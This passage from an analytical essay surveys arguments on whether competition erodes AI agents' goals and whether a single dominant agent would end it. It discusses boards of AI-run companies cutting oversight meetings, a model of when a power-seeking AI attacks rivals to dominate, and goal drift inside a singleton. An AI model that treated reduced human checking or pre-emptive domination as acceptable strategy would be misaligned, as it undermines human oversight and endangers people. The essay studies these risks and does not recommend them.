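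Distance is another reason to agree on rules early. Sandberg thinks large-scale settlement need not waste many resources, but warns that nobody can enforce rules between colonies that have lost contact, so the losses could be enormous if colonists leave without good ones. Resources may be far more valuable if saved for the far future, when a colder universe will make computing more efficient. Sandberg says using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

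### Critch and Christiano on competitive pressure

Critch, who writes about companies on Earth rather than locusts in space, is more pessimistic about whether values can survive competition. He compares competitive pressure to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of the walkers, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one person. The pressure to produce works similarly in his stories of automated companies, so changing the goals of one AI or one company may achieve little.

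In the discussion below his post, Critch applied this to goals. He expects that agents that plan to use their resources only to acquire more will beat agents that also want something else, such as good relationships between parents and their children.

Christiano replied that competition makes companies produce and save, but doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. A company loyal to its shareholders could automate as fast as the others, join the same network of trades and still pay its shareholders in the end. If the companies in Critch's story never pay their shareholders, Christiano thinks it must be because people failed to give the individual AIs the right goals.

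Christiano also thinks pure accumulators have only a tiny competitive advantage. Suppose everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one agent saves 95 percent. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the agent's share will have fallen by about half. If an agent's growth rate is proportional to its saving rate, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster. A bounded agent has even less reason to worry, because its holdings will have grown thousands of times while its share declined.

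Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree and that small losses accumulate. If a company kept 99.99 percent of its loyalty each time it changed, it would have practically none left after a million changes. In a scenario he described, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the company's board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them to keep up with its competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never manage to agree. Christiano considers an AI that drifts from what its owners want whenever they stop checking to be a standard example of a badly designed one, so he didn't accept this as a case of competition defeating a well-designed AI.

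The two agree that competing companies would invest nearly as much as they can, whatever their owners want, so a company with modest owners would grow like the rest. They disagree about whether the owners' goals would survive, and much of that depends on how much checking slows a company down. Suppose a company that does no checking grows by 5 percent a period, and another company starts at the same size.

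| Share of growth lost to checking | Periods until the company is half the size of its rival |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,455 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 50% | 29 |

If occasional checks are enough, Christiano is right that the disadvantage is too small to matter for a very long time. If people have to approve every decision, Critch's boards would lose quickly and would be under great pressure to stop checking. Neither had measured how much checking is needed. Critch accepts that supporting human values would be a tiny burden in the long run, but he thinks ignoring them could give an agent a larger advantage early on, while several powerful AI systems are growing quickly.

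For bounded agents, the slow drift in goals that Critch describes seems a more realistic danger than lacking the resources to compete. A sand counter that copies its rivals' growth has to keep building successors, and a fault in any of them could change the goal from "count this beach" to "count every beach". An agent that stays small builds fewer successors, so there are fewer chances for this to happen.

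### When a bounded agent can stay small

An agent that copies its rivals' growth can keep its bounded goal, but it no longer behaves modestly. To keep both the goal and the modest behavior, it has to be safe without matching that growth. At least four conditions could make this possible.

The simplest way for a bounded agent to keep its goals among expanding rivals is to have secure holdings. An agent that only wants to keep a beach, for example, can ignore its rivals however large they become, provided nobody can take the beach and the agent doesn't have to outbid richer rivals for something like electricity. On Earth, this security would probably have to come from courts and governments, which powerful rivals could take control of. In space, it might come from distance and from the owner's ability to destroy what an invader wants.

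When holdings are not secure, an agent can still stay small if defending them takes few resources. In the contest model, agents with a large defensive advantage devote almost nothing to arms. The agent would have to keep its defenses effective, though, because a rival that keeps growing can also put more resources into getting around them. This is harder for an agent with one vulnerable thing to protect than for one that can keep copies of everything it needs.

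Allies can protect an agent that could not protect itself. Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Ten agents with 10 units each are individually weaker than a rival with 50, but together they have twice as much. They need to act early, since a rival that grows by 5 percent a period would overtake the whole group in about 15 periods. Each would also prefer to let the other nine do the work. Christiano worries that agents with simple, explicit goals might form coalitions more easily than people do. That could help sand counters, who can state exactly what they want and don't conflict as long as they want different beaches.

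Enforceable agreements could remove the need to grow. Shulman, in a discussion with Critch, thought this realistic for AI on Earth because a few governments have power over most of the leading companies. He thought these governments were few enough to bargain and had strong reasons to prevent their own destruction, especially if their AI advisers warned them honestly. He acknowledged that this could change if small companies or countries caught up with the leading powers in AI. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

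An agreement also requires a way to check that everyone is keeping it. Counting an agent's servers is easier than finding out what it wants, so a limit on servers is easier to enforce than a promise to have modest goals. But a bounded agent that has already copied its rivals owns as many servers as they do. It would have to give up most of them before anyone could see that it was different, and it could do that safely only if its rivals gave theirs up too.

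## Whether a single dominant agent would end the pressure

Rivals that would all prefer to stop growing may still need something that makes each of them stop. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that if competition is leading toward a future nobody would want, only a singleton could change that course. Bostrom's singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

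### Why local control might fail

Bostrom argues from three premises: selection continues unless someone controls it, it may favor traits that nobody values, and no local power can control it alone.

Bostrom argues that the first premise is consistent with two centuries of rising living standards. The economy has outgrown the population, he says, only because most people don't try to have as many children as possible and because children take years to grow up. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every week, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten weeks, and average income would fall until the copies could barely afford to run.

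Bostrom illustrates what selection might favor by imagining uploads, digital copies of human minds. They hire specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make their decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less productive and fall behind. The economy might end up very rich, with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. Carlsmith thinks the result could be less bleak, because even agents that only wanted to spread would need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself.

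Stopping unwanted kinds of mind from appearing would be difficult. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn or combine parts. Some people alive today would already give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits help minds spread, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of mind that people value.

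Suppose outsourcers own half of a country's resources and their holdings grow by 5 percent a year, while the other residents' holdings grow by 2 percent. An annual tax of 1.5 percent on the outsourcers' holdings, paid to the others, would make both groups grow by 3.5 percent and keep their shares equal. But a neighboring country that started with the same resources, and had only outsourcers and no tax, would have twice the first country's resources after about 48 years. The tax would stop selection among the first country's residents, but selection would resume among countries. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might abandon the tax immediately, in which case fear of rivals would cause the change before selection could.

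The neighbor's growth matters only if the neighbor can take what the first country has, or if it claims resources the first country wanted. Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold forever. Even if they did, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else. A sand counter wouldn't care about that loss. The argument for a singleton is therefore stronger for someone with open-ended values than for an agent with a bounded goal, which needs only security.

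### What a singleton would still expand for

A single dominant agent with an open-ended goal would keep expanding even without rivals. One with a bounded goal has less reason to grow, but it might still expand out of concern about rivals it hasn't met. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition would return whenever civilizations from different planets met.

The contest model gives some idea of how much this worry could matter. If each unit of equipment lowers its owner's utility by a billionth, two equal rivals acquire 250 million units each. If each sees only one chance in a million that the other exists and will attack, each acquires 250. With the same odds but a loss of a trillionth per unit, each would acquire 250,000. An unlikely threat can therefore justify a large stockpile if each unit lowers utility by a small enough amount. Self-copying space probes might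 make the loss that small.

Sending out probes could also create the rivals the singleton fears. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one that any offspring must share this desire. The singleton would make its checks stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection approached zero. But the checks would have to improve faster than the colonies multiplied. If the number of probes doubled each generation while each probe's chance of a fault halved, the expected number of rebels per generation would stay the same.

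A sand counter could easily delay colonization until it had reliable controls, since distant colonies would give it nothing but safety.

### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton would have no outside rivals, but its parts could still compete with each other. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* compares states to bodies made of cells, but notes that people within a society compete in markets, in politics and for status. A singleton's copies might similarly compete for processors, and its officials for budgets and promotions.

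Suppose an AI singleton assigns each of its copies to guard a stretch of beach and gives more processors to those that report more threats. Slightly more suspicious copies would get more processors and could run more copies of themselves. Eventually most of the singleton's thinking might happen in copies that saw threats everywhere, and it would build defenses the original would have considered pointless.

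A singleton is defined as able to stop internal threats to its supremacy, so it is partly true by definition that it could control evolution. But the definition doesn't guarantee that its goals will stay the same. If officials who enjoy expansion gradually replace those who don't, the singleton's goals can change from bounded to open-ended without anyone challenging its supremacy.

There are ways to resist this drift. Assadi points out that AI systems don't have to age or die, which removes one of the main reasons human societies change their values. Assadi adds that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted. Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an upload that wants to modify itself first makes a copy and gives the copy the power to reverse the changes. In the beach example, the singleton could compare its guards with the original before letting them run more copies.

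A singleton would not have to regulate everything. Bostrom would leave most unconscious agents alone, because many are useful and only some threaten the resources of the minds he values. *The Choice Transition*, a forum post about deliberately steering the future, describes a force that might stay influential forever by shaping which new forces emerge, without controlling everything. The post doesn't assume that a ruling minority would do the steering.

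### Whether one agent would come to dominate

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from small bands of people to states and international organizations. Assadi agrees that the trend exists but observes that no government has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can still support life.

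AI might produce a singleton much faster. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, model a race between two AIs that seek power. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to finish its defenses before then. The first AI comes to dominate if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If the lag is 60 days and a defense takes 3, any attack that takes less than 63 days succeeds. If the lag is only 15 days, an attack that takes 30 comes too late. The time an AI needs to become capable of either doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both.

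If attacking is quicker than defending, the first AI wins even with a tiny lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacking may be quicker in computer security when neither side invests much. Suppose a system has 100 equally obvious flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one. The attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding one that the defender has not fixed. If the defender finds and fixes 99, the attacker's chance drops to 1 percent.

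The AI's goals also affect whether it attacks. In a version of the model where AIs maximize expected utility, the first AI compares the expected utility of attacking its rival with that of leaving it alone. In the examples below, victory is worth 100 and a failed attack is worth 0.

| First AI | Value of leaving the rival alone | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal, would get a fifth of the resources | 20 | 20% |
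| Bounded goal, nearly sure of being left alone | 95 | 95% |
| Bounded goal, sees a 60% chance that the rival will destroy it | 38 | 38% |

A bounded goal makes domination less attractive, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, but fear of a rival can cancel much of this effect. The AI in the last row would do better to defend itself than to dominate, if it could. In the model, a leader can complete its defense in time unless that takes longer than the rival's lag and attack time combined, so a bounded AI with a long lead should rarely need to dominate. But the model assumes a completed defense works permanently, which may not be true if the rival keeps growing.

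These incentives make an AI with an open-ended goal more likely to become a singleton. Having removed all its rivals, it would no longer need to expand defensively, but its goal would probably still give it a reason to expand.

More competitors make domination less likely. The first AI has to defeat all of them, the gaps between them are shorter, and an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend than to attack. The model leaves out bargaining, which could also prevent an attack if the AIs had enough to gain from trade.

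### Stopping the competition without one ruler

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces even though almost nobody would have chosen it. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity.

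A world government could prevent such a future, but Assadi thinks strong agreements among several powers or a strong advantage for defense could too. The sea once gave some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands that kind of advantage, because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

To estimate the risk, Assadi multiplies three probabilities: that there will be no world government, that there will be no strong agreements either, and that defense will have no strong advantage either. Leaving aside extinction and takeover by AI, if each is 50 percent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent. For that minimum to fall below 1 percent, each would have to be about 20 percent.

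The calculation assumes that competition is certain to determine the future if all three protections are missing. That seems too strong while technology is changing quickly because, as Assadi points out, a practice can become obsolete before selection has spread it. The assumption is more plausible over very long periods, if technology eventually stops improving.

Agreements can work without a ruler to enforce them. In the 1970s, licensed fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot over each day. They monitored each other and enforced the rules themselves. Agreements between great powers are harder, partly because a deal can change their relative strength. If two countries agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the larger share might make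 the stronger country stronger still, and it could then demand more.

One remedy is for each country to deposit money that it loses if it is caught breaking the agreement. If a country would gain 10 by cheating and could lose a deposit of 15, it has reason to comply only if the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their agreement, provided neither side could hide a flaw in the design. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty, and the software had to cheat without appearing to. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have dismantled fakes and kept its warheads.

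Agreements between AI and people may be harder still. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that missing information and an inability to make binding promises are especially likely to cause conflict between the two. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work.

The disagreement over whether only a singleton could control evolution is partly about what counts as a singleton. Bostrom uses the term broadly enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code whose followers favor each other, so that everyone else gains by joining. But a strong advantage for defense is a real alternative to a singleton, because it would let agents ignore their rivals without coordinating.

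### What suppressing competition could cost

If a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilization. Bostrom notes that a state that ruins its economy today may fall behind its neighbors, lose people to them or learn from their example, but a bad singleton would have no neighbors. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. For such reasons, Assadi thinks it may be better to promote agreements among states than a world government.

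Competition corrects wastefulness in a ruler more reliably than cruelty, since a cruel ruler can still be efficient. It also does not protect against the traits Bostrom fears, since they would spread because they are efficient.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful AIs would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose one AI in ten shares human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 90 percent chance of not sharing them. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions with others. But this reasoning depends on the AIs' values being independent. If similar training gave them all the same fault, none might be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs.

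Carlsmith compares suppressing competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who favor central control may picture an ideal version of it but get totalitarianism, incompetence or the complacency of a monopoly. Central control might also require more foresight than anyone has, since selection works at many levels at once. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to contain agents with locust-like values.

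A singleton could allow some kinds of competition and forbid others. Bostrom suggests that a good one might maintain a variety of societies. If these societies couldn't conquer each other but their residents were free to move, badly run societies would lose people, and selection would favor the ones where people wanted to live. With digital minds, the singleton would also have to limit copying, because a society could otherwise grow by manufacturing contented residents instead of attracting them.
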